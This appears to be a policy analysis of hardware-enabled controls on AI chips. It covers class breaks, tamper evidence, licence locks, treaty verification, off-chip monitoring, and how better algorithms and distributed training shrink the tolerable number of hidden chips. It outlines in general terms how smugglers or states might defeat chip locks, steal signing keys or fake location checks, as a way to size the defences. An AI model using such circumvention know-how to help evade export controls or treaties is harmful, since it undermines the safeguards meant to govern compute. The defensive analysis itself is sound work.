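A class break, in which one flaw or stolen secret defeats every chip of a design, removes this protection. E then rises to the size of the whole monitored fleet of that design, and the hours needed per chip no longer matter. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who is sceptical of governing AI through chips, argues that the cost of an attack must rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A general software flaw doesn't meet this requirement because an attacker pays to find it only once. If finding it cost $10 million and the attacker used it on 100,000 chips, the cost would be $100 per chip.

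*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) also puts protection against cheap attacks on thousands of chips ahead of protection against attacks that need delicate work or expensive equipment. It describes a licensing system that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The system has its own possible class break, because anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences. The paper suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that a thief would need more than one key.

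Giving each batch of chips its own key, as Petrie proposes in the later design, limits the damage if a key is stolen. Suppose a fleet of 5 million chips is divided into 100 batches of 50,000. A thief would need seven keys to exceed a tolerance of 320,000 chips. But one key would be enough to exceed a tolerance of 3,200, and the regulator would need more than 1,500 batches to keep a single key within that tolerance. The keys also have to be stored in separate places, or one burglary could capture them all.

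Batch keys do not help if every chip shares the same design flaw. The later design therefore puts thousands of independent security blocks on each chip, and the blocks can use several kinds of cryptography. To use the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the parts that do the computing. 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's area. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against physical attacks, judging by the space such protection takes in bank cards and payment terminals.

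How long a class break lasts depends on where the flaw is. A manufacturer can correct many firmware flaws with an update, but Baker and colleagues note that hardware flaws usually last for the life of the chip, so finding them before deployment is worth a lot of money. A flaw that unlocked 10,000 H100s would free about $300 million worth of hardware, yet companies that pay outsiders to report flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips, along with government-run tests that simulate attacks.

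### Tamper-evident and tamper-resistant designs

A tamper-evident design leaves traces of interference, such as a broken seal. A tamper-resistant design makes interference difficult, slow or expensive. A tamper-responsive enclosure is a stronger kind of tamper-resistant design that uses sensors to detect an intrusion, then erases the chip's secret keys or permanently disables the chip.

| Design | What it contributes | What it presupposes |
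|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Shows that someone has interfered | Inspectors can visit, recognise the traces and report in time |
| Tamper-resistant | Delays the attacker or raises the cost | The attacker needs many chips and has no class break |
| Tamper-responsive | Disables the chip during the attack | The sensors keep working without outside power and cannot be fooled |

Tamper evidence is simpler to build than a tamper-responsive enclosure, which probably needs a battery and must also let out the heat of chips that use up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and continuous video that nuclear inspectors use, and point out that data centres usually have cameras already. Experts can defeat some older seals, but would struggle to do so across a large part of a data centre without leaving a trace.

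Tamper evidence and tamper resistance work best together, because resistance gives inspectors time to find the evidence. Suppose inspectors check 300 random chips a month in a fleet of a million, and an attacker with 50 workstations alters 150 chips a day. After 30 days, 4,500 chips carry traces of tampering, and the sample has a 74% chance of including at least one. By the end of the second month, the attacker has altered 9,000 chips, and the combined chance of detection is 98%. If the tolerance is 10,000 altered chips, inspectors will probably discover the attack in time. If it is 320, the attacker reaches it in just over two days, and the first monthly sample would have a 9% chance of including an altered chip.

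The calculation assumes that inspectors can tell tampering from repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run by Meta on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. If half of all interruptions required opening an enclosure, a fleet of a million chips with the same interruption rate would have about 270 legitimate openings a day. Owners could avoid some of these openings by installing spare chips and leaving failed ones in place. Inspectors would still need to witness the other repairs or review video of them, because otherwise a broken seal would be weak evidence of cheating.

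CNAS says tamper evidence may be enough wherever inspectors can visit occasionally. It proposes developing tamper-evident chips first, then stronger protection that reduces the need for visits. It distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Tamper evidence can deter a covert adversary, which breaks the rules only if it expects to hide the violation. An open adversary has already accepted discovery, so evidence of tampering neither deters it nor gives the other side new information.

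### How secure the guarantee processor has to be

Designers have changed their requirements for the guarantee processor, which would check an accelerator's work from inside a secure enclosure. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called it essential that nobody could bypass the check, even through highly sophisticated tampering, without making the chip permanently inoperable. A month later, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) still required resistance to tampering by states, but said it was uncertain how much security engineers could achieve and that the answer would determine where the devices were suitable for use.

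By April 2025 the same group had relaxed its position. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) kept resistance to tampering by states as the goal but acknowledged that early versions might have to compromise on security. In the companion report on technical options, Petrie and Aarne wrote that the system should make circumvention not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, and that it need not withstand every possible attack.

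The tamper resistance required also depends on the purpose. Tamper evidence is enough to verify past use, as long as nobody can interfere with a large number of devices undetected. A promise about future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it.

Petrie and Aarne support their cost-based standard by citing the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say makes secret violations more costly through surprise inspections. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no routine inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while a party to it. The standard is still reasonable, but the example shows that a ban does little to raise the cost of cheating without inspections.

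### Three kinds of attacker

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" is not a yes-or-no property and divides attackers by their resources:

- **Companies** want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They would mostly exploit weaknesses in firmware or licence checks, and existing techniques can in principle stop them.
- **Well-funded groups outside government** can attack some chips physically, but not on an industrial scale. Protection works if getting around it costs more than complying.
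- **States** have specialised laboratories and can alter or reverse-engineer individual chips. Ansari considers it more dangerous that a state could insert a backdoor during design or manufacturing, because it would then be in a whole production run.

For states, Ansari recommends a standard like the IAEA's. A state might succeed in attacking its own chips, but the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can later find by examining the chips or spotting gaps in the register. This is a realistic goal for secret violations, but it protects an agreement only if inspectors find the evidence while the other side can still respond.

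The standard for groups outside government does not fit smugglers and their customers. A barred buyer has no legal way to get the chips, so the buyer compares the cost of defeating a chip's controls with the value of using the chip.

Ansari also considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to alter thousands of chips individually. That may be too confident, because at $30,000 per chip, altering 10,000 would cost $300 million, which a major power could afford for a project it considered vital. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state openly leaving a treaty and assigning thousands of technical experts to the problem. They also find it hard to estimate the cost of defeating each additional device. Without that figure, nobody can replace the invented 8 hours in the workstation example with a measured value. O'Gara and colleagues still list protection against well-resourced attackers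 as an open challenge.

### Raising a smuggler's costs

Export controls tolerate a large amount of leakage, so even imperfect locks can help. Take a buyer who pays $30,000 for an H100 and another $20,000 to defeat its licence lock, and suppose one attempt in five destroys the chip. The cost of each working chip is

($30,000 + $20,000) ÷ 0.8 = $62,500.

The lock would more than double the price of 10,000 working chips, from $300 million to $625 million. How much this would reduce smuggling depends on what Chinese buyers are willing to pay.

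Tamper evidence is useful while a chip is in a country that allows inspections, such as Malaysia or Singapore, but of little use once smugglers have moved it to China, where American inspectors are unlikely to see it. The only protection left is then a lock that works without inspectors. The lock has to stop the chip when a licence expires because, as Petrie explains, a regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

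Location checks depend on keeping each chip's identity key secret. If a smuggler copied a chip's key, a device in Malaysia could answer location checks for a chip in China. Every chip should have its own key, so that stealing one does not reveal the rest. If copying a key took as long as defeating a chip in the workstation example, faking the locations of 300,000 chips would take more than five years with 50 workstations. A flaw that exposed every key at once would make the reporting system unreliable, and the government might not realise it.

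Firmware-based licensing could arrive soonest. In 2024, Petrie estimated that it might be ready within a year if existing chips had the necessary security features, which public documents suggested the H100 did. Physical attacks could defeat it, but possibly not on thousands of chips. It cannot help with smuggled chips whose owners never install the update, so it would mainly help with new exports that leave the factory with the lock active.

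### Honest metering at companies that can be audited

A domestic regulator needs less tamper resistance because it can send auditors, question staff and impose penalties. It mainly needs to know that a company's meters have counted its operations accurately. For the near term, Ansari suggests adapting chips' existing counters where cloud providers cooperate, and using enclosed guarantee processors where the regulator needs more assurance. The existing counters cost the least but are the easiest to falsify.

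Petrie and Aarne treat a domestic AI developer as a covert adversary. The company would probably let only a few trusted employees know about the tampering, because of the risk of whistleblowers, and random inspections would limit it to tampering with chips it could plausibly report as lost. A company with 100,000 chips might claim to have lost 1% of them, or 1,000. Those chips would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which takes about 790 H100s, but far fewer than the 32,000 needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A regulator enforcing the EU's threshold would therefore have to investigate even small losses.

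A small conspiracy can still do a lot of damage if it finds a flaw that works everywhere. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in technical changes to cheat on emissions tests. Falsified metering software could likewise affect every chip in a company's fleet without anyone opening a server. A firmware flaw would also let the company deny that it meant to cheat. Auditors should therefore check meter readings against outside evidence, such as electricity bills and training records, in addition to looking for broken seals.

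### Agreements between states

States have to deal with both secret cheating and open withdrawal. Tamper evidence with inspections can address secret cheating, but only if both sides trust the hardware, and a state may have helped design or manufacture the devices that monitor it. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the guarantee processor's full design and letting each side monitor production. Changes to the rules could require approval from a group of states, so that no single government could rewrite them.

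Open withdrawal is harder to stop. A state that seized a million monitored chips and could use them freely would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 29 days. Expiring licences help only if they last much less time than that. With seven-day licences, the state would complete about a quarter of the run before the chips stopped. If it then had to defeat the chips one at a time with 50 workstations, it would need about 540 days to finish the run, but only 22 days if it had prepared a class break in advance.

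The guarantee-processor proposal gives the example of a chip that must install an update every three months to keep working. That is often enough for routine security fixes but not to stop this breakout. The other states could shorten the interval, but they would have to do so before the seizure, because the seizing state could refuse the update that shortened it. For the embedded design, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which allows time to restore communications after a network failure. Owners could save up licences before a breakout, so Petrie's 2024 paper proposes that regulators require proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones.

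Somebody must have the power to withhold licences, which is itself a risk. If every licence needs signatures from both the United States and China, either country can stop the other's monitored chips during an unrelated dispute. If one signature is enough, either can keep its own chips running after breaking the agreement. A compromise would be to let any three of a group of five states issue a licence, but the United States and China would have to trust the other three. Losing all the signing keys would permanently disable every chip, so Petrie recommends secure backups in several places.

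Short licences and per-chip protection could add months to the time available for a response under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. They would add almost no time under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because a million seized chips would complete a run of that size in about 40 minutes, long before any practical licence expired.

### Why sceptics distrust hardware security

Computer chips have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues found several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets had defeated the hardware protections of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the technologies that it and its competitor AMD make for protecting confidential data and verifying a computer's integrity. Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to put speed and early release ahead of security.

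Some products have become harder to tamper with. People used to bypass the iPhone's restrictions routinely, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have not been updated for years. Rohlf acknowledges the iPhone's record but expects anyone trying to defeat export controls to spend far more than someone trying to unlock a phone. That is a good reason not to infer that AI chips would be secure because phones are, especially when the attacker is a state.

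Existing accelerators are weak against physical attack because their security features were designed for the risks of sharing a cloud machine, as Ansari notes, citing RAND. Specialised security devices resist physical attack better. According to Petrie and Aarne, nobody has publicly broken the current devices from IBM and Private Machines, although someone did break an older IBM model. Engineers would still have to adapt this protection to AI chips, which run much hotter, and Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best enclosures.

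Supply chains are the hardest problem for treaties. If a state puts a backdoor in a design, every chip made from that design contains it. Examiners could then expose the backdoor by taking apart a single chip, but they might not recognise it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites research showing that a manufacturer can make malicious changes that are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, adds that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

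One manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design would normally require several approvals and become known to many people in the company. These procedures protect against a dishonest employee, but much less against a government that controls the manufacturer and can order its staff to cooperate.

Rohlf also argues that controls offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has them, because an adversary will use chips without controls. If the rule has a tolerance, this is true only when the chips without controls exceed it on their own, as China's domestic production might under many possible treaties.

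### Monitoring outside the chip

Because of these problems, some researchers would rely on separate devices, such as the network taps and power sensors that Baker and colleagues describe. These devices would not have to compete on speed, so their makers could prioritize security.

Cankaya proposes a system in which neither state has to trust the other's chips:

1. Taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and turn it into short digital fingerprints. Only the fingerprints go to the verifier.
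2. The owner keeps the original data, or enough information to reproduce it.
3. The verifier later picks fingerprints at random, and the owner must provide the matching data inside an isolated part of the data centre.
4. Each side uses its own computers to repeat the work and check it against the rules. Only the agreed result leaves the room.

An owner who cannot produce the matching data fails the check. Optical splitters send the same signals to both sides, so each can see whether the other's equipment is leaking secrets or sending false results. The splitters contain no computer logic and are simple enough for both sides to inspect.

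Cankaya relies on the fact that a covert adversary must stay hidden every time, and that a single mistake can expose the whole effort. But an attacker could practise in secret on a copy of the system and then use only the methods that had worked reliably. An unexplained mismatch might also be an innocent fault, so the two sides would need a procedure for settling such cases before either accused the other of cheating.

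The system is a working draft that still needs testing, and it depends on guarding buildings rather than trusting chips. Cankaya expects states to use cameras, sensors or carefully chosen guards to watch who enters and which equipment they touch. Random inspections would check the equipment. A state that refuses this access cannot use the system to prove its compliance.

Replacing a faulty monitor would cost much less than replacing an AI chip. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 4 million H100s, 1% would be about $1.2 billion. A class break would still be serious, but states could afford to replace the monitors.

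External measurements are less precise than records from inside a chip, so Baker and colleagues consider them best suited to agreements that can accept a small share of undeclared computing. If sensors measured the work of a 5-million-chip fleet only to within 2%, the equivalent of 100,000 chips might go undetected. An agreement that tolerates the equivalent of 320,000 undetected chips could accept that error, but one that tolerates only 3,200 would need an error below 0.064%, even if the state had no hidden chips. Greater precision might require a sensor or tap for every chip.

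Monitors outside the chip also cannot stop a state from expelling inspectors and continuing to compute. The other side would notice immediately that the reports had stopped, but this would not slow the breakout. Baker and colleagues describe a possible addition, a tamper-resistant server enclosure that blocks work that breaks the rules. To delay the breakout, the enclosure would have to keep working after the inspectors had left, even if the state attacked it openly.

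## How the tolerable quantity changes over time

All the tolerances calculated so far are for 2026. The tolerance shrinks over time when a rule is meant to keep a particular capability out of reach, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. A hidden cluster too small to train a dangerous model today may be large enough in 2029. If the rule is instead meant to preserve a lead, the tolerance can grow, because a given number of smuggled chips will matter less to the balance between the United States and China as the world's stock of chips grows.

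### Better algorithms shrink the tolerance

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of a each year, the tolerance after t years is

Q*(t) = Q*(0) / a^t.

If the tolerable quantity falls by a factor of three each year, a tolerance of 10,000 H100e drops to about 370 after three years (10,000 ÷ 3³). Scher and Thiergart apply the same rate to training, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

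The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It is probably too low for current models. Ho reviewed the evidence again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and guessed that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. This guess includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

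Other recent estimates are both higher and lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on a common scale and found a factor of about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models that reached a given level of ability with record-low compute. The median yearly factor was 16, a weighted average was 60, and the overall guess for the following year was 20. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a factor of 1.6 when the training data and model size stay the same. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combined four estimates into a factor of 2.5, giving most weight to the cost of running models rather than training them.

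| Estimate | Yearly factor (range) | What remains of a 10,000 H100e tolerance after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 2,400 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 640 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 (1.5–64) | 370 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (2–50) | 46 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 (2–50) | 10 |
| MIRI | 20 (2–200) | 1 |

The estimates differ partly because there is little data. A common method is to pick a level of ability, find successive models that reach it with less compute, and fit a line through them. A few unusual models can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two models would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

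Researchers also dispute where the gains come from. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older kinds of language model with and without individual improvements. They attributed most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the Transformer, which is the design behind most current language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scales. A modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the gains would have been much smaller if developers had not also been adding compute. Tadepalli calculates from the same experiments that improvements independent of scale amounted to a factor of only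 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. At that rate, a tolerance of 10,000 H100e would fall only to about 7,700 after three years.

If this is right, a cheat with a small hidden cluster would benefit less from new methods than a leading company does. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for 10²³ are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test post-training or better data. Ho thinks these explain much of the recent progress, and a cheat could use them on a small cluster. A verifier should therefore plan for a factor of about 10 and treat 3 as an optimistic case.

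A treaty meant to block whatever a run of 10²⁷ FLOP can produce in 2026 can tolerate about 320,000 hidden H100e if the parties need 90 days to respond. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, the tolerance drops to 320 in three years, the same as under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP today. The coverage required of a fleet of 10 million chips then rises from 96.8% to 99.997%. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the tolerance drops to about 12,000 H100e over the same period. Leaving the treaty's limit at 10²⁷ FLOP would keep the legal tolerance at 320,000, but the limit would no longer block the capability.

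An agreement could slow the decline by restricting research. MIRI's team has guessed that progress would fall to about a third of its current rate without the top 500 researchers. If the current rate is a tenfold improvement each year, a third of that, measured in orders of magnitude, is a factor of about 2.2 each year. After three years, the 320,000 would then have fallen to 32,000 rather than to 320.

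Automated research could instead reduce the tolerable quantity. In Tadepalli's model, progress feeds on itself only if AI systems become able to do more research tasks and cheaper to run, both fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably hold back such a feedback loop, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement within a year at about 15%. Such an improvement would reduce a tolerance of 320,000 chips to about three.

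Better hardware also adds to the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it lets the same compute fit in a smaller building, though the tolerance stays the same because a faster chip counts as more H100e. The same compute also gets cheaper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which would cut the price of a 10,000 H100e cluster by more than half in three years.

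### Growth in world compute raises the tolerance

For a rule meant to preserve a lead, the relevant trend is the growth of the world's stock of AI compute. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

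Suppose export controls can tolerate a leak of 3% of the world's new chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a world total of about 15.7 million H100e in December 2025. If additions grow 2.5 times a year, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of that total, or 9.4 million. The tolerable leak for that year would be about 280,000 H100e, and it would grow 2.5 times a year if the trend continued.

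| Year | New chips worldwide (H100e) | 3% of new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.4 million | 280,000 |
| 2026 | 24 million | 710,000 |
| 2027 | 59 million | 1.8 million |
| 2028 | 147 million | 4.4 million |

Although the permitted share stays the same, the permitted leak grows almost sixteenfold from 2025 to 2028, when it reaches 4.4 million chips. Those chips could complete a run of more than 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, so a constant share does not keep a rival below a fixed level of capability. If better algorithms also made each chip ten times as productive every year, the chips leaked in 2028 could do the work of nearly 16,000 times as many H100s as the tolerance allowed in 2025. American officials who want to preserve a lead could accept this leak, but those who want to keep China from a particular military capability could not.

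The tolerable leakage grows only if the rival's other sources of compute grow no faster than the leader's. With ChinaTalk's medians and a target ratio of 6, it is 470,000 H100e. If every quantity in the formula grew 2.5 times in a year, the tolerable leakage would rise to about 1.2 million. If China's legal imports, domestic production and rented compute tripled instead, it would fall to zero.

Counting in H100e also misses improvements in how well chips run trained models. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. A rival that received 3% of the world's computing power as older chips would have less than 3% of the world's capacity to run agents.

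### Training over distant sites

Limits on cluster size assume that a large training run needs its chips close together, because they must constantly exchange results. That assumption is weakening. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a run over several of their own data centres from communities that train models over the internet.

Companies can split training between distant sites with little loss of speed. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centres some 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it got at one site. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

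Internet connections are far slower. At a typical home upload speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with the ordinary method would take about 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. Developers can also compress those changes by rounding the numbers and sending only the largest ones.

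The largest reported training run over the internet is *Covenant-72B*, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model and compressed the exchanged data more than 146-fold. Its developers called it the largest collaborative run of its kind when they published it in March 2026. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens (short pieces of text), so each trillion tokens would have taken about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of the EU's threshold.

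*Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run, Pluralis-8B, that relied mostly on consumer graphics cards. 330 machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. This comes to about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which 19 H100s at 40% utilisation could have delivered in the same time. Each participant held only part of the model, so the method also works on machines too small to hold all of it.

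In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. They could still become large enough to matter for the stricter rules. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

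A state or company that already owns the chips doesn't have to recruit volunteers, so the main drawback of spreading them across distant sites is lower efficiency. In published tests of DiLoCo, training at eight sites instead of one had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. To complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, a cheat would therefore need 4,800 H100e at eight sites instead of 3,200 at one. Each site would have only 600, few enough for its cooling equipment to look like a hotel's. The tolerable number of chips rises by half, but the chips become much harder to find.

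The same methods weaken the limit in the November 2026 export rule. If the efficiency loss kept growing at the same rate, 100 sites with 700 H100e each would be equivalent to about 28,500 H100e at one site, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days. The rule counts linked sites together, so this arrangement would probably violate it. But sites are harder to recognise as linked when they exchange compressed data only occasionally.

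### Distillation and run-time compute

Distillation can cut training compute by far more than the factor of ten that Pistillo and Villalobos suggested regulators allow for. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. If a frontier model were as easy to copy, the tolerance of 320,000 H100e would fall to about 10,000. DistilBERT is small and old, so this is only a sign of what might be possible.

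Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. As Ho notes, it reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but does not by itself take a developer beyond them. If a treaty stopped everyone short of a dangerous capability, a cheat would therefore have no model with that capability to copy. Export controls lack this protection, because Chinese companies can learn from American models sold to the public. The capability gap can then narrow even if the compute ratio stays at 6.

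Spending more compute when a model runs is another way around limits on training. On some science and mathematics tests, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, matched the gain from roughly ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study that compares this gain, on some tests, to the gain from the Transformer. The extra running cost limits how widely a cheat can use the method, but this cost is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about 3.

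A stock of chips too small to train a dangerous model may still be large enough to run one. This matters most when a state already has a capable model, because a limit on new training would leave chips available to run that model for longer or in more copies. If the danger comes from use, the tolerable quantity of undetected chips has to account for running models as well as training them.

### The dispute over compute as a measure

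These trends support the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. She thinks compute thresholds as governments currently use them are likely to fail, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. For example, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much better on a broad test of knowledge. A regulator looking only at compute would treat the two models alike.

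In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, outsiders can check it, and it correlates with what models can do. They argue that regulators should use it to decide which models to examine, then rely on evaluations and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. Testing every model for every danger would be slow, and it can't start until there is a model to test.

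For domestic licensing, this is a good answer to the half of the objection about harmless models. If the filter catches one, the developer has to do some paperwork, and a later evaluation corrects the mistake. But nobody evaluates a dangerous model that stays below the threshold. A regulator can reduce that risk by adding other triggers, such as high test scores, distillation from a frontier model or a large number of users.

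Verifiers of an arms-control agreement can't evaluate a model that a rival has trained in secret, so hidden chips may be all they can hope to find. Hooker's criticism is therefore most damaging to these agreements, which have the fewest alternatives to measuring compute. Export controls depend less on the exact link between compute and danger, because they concern how much compute one country has relative to another, and both can use similar algorithms. The comparison becomes misleading if one country's algorithms are much better, or if one can copy the other's models.

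Growth in training compute and improvements in algorithms also explain why experts can disagree about whether to raise or lower a legal threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. That makes sense if the purpose is to cover only the leading models, since their training compute has doubled about every six months. If the purpose is to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, the threshold must fall as better algorithms let developers reach that ability with less compute. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold but contains no formula for doing so.

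### How often to review each target

A safety margin determines how long a shrinking tolerance stays valid. If a verifier can reliably detect violations m times smaller than Q*, the margin lasts

t = ln(m) / ln(a) years.

| Yearly factor a | Detects half of Q* (m = 2) | Detects a tenth of Q* (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 25 months |
| 10 | 4 months | 12 months |
| 50 | 2 months | 7 months |

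With a tenfold margin, the parties to an arms-control agreement could reasonably review the limit every six months, which would be often enough even at a factor of 50. With only a twofold margin, they would need a review about every three months at Ho's best guess. Negotiating a new limit that often is unrealistic, so they would do better to agree on a schedule of falling limits in advance and use the reviews to adjust it. They would also need a way to call an emergency review, because a sudden advance in automated research could use up any margin between meetings.

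A yearly review is probably enough for domestic licensing, where one government can change the threshold and inspect companies between reviews. California already reviews its definitions annually. Since the compute needed could fall tenfold between reviews, a cautious regulator would require companies to notify it when they reach a tenth of the level that triggers full duties.

A yearly review is also enough for export controls, and a late review does less harm. A fixed allowance of 280,000 H100e would fall from 3% of the world's new chips in 2025 to 1.2% in 2026, so an outdated number would make the rule stricter than necessary, unless the rival's compute from other sources had jumped. Officials should therefore recalculate the ratio whenever new estimates of Chinese chip production or compute rental appear. Epoch AI's new database of chip imports, which puts China's share of the AI compute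 installed since 2022 at about 10%, makes this easier. A limit on cluster size needs its own review, because the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Chips last much longer than any of these intervals. Old chips matter less to export controls each year as the total stock grows, but they matter more to a rule against a fixed capability. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an H100 hidden in 2026 could do in 2029 what would have taken 27 H100s in 2026. Inspectors should not disregard missing chips just because leading companies no longer want them.

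New security features also take years to develop and deploy. Ansari cites four years for wide deployment on top of CNAS's estimate of development time, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the tolerance fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would drop from 320,000 H100e to about 760 in five and a half years and about 50 in eight. A lock designed only to stop an attacker from freeing 320,000 chips would then be inadequate, because freeing a thousand would be enough to defeat the rule. Engineers should therefore design for the later tolerance and make any compute limits in the chip adjustable by a secure update, since nobody can replace the whole fleet every time the tolerance changes.
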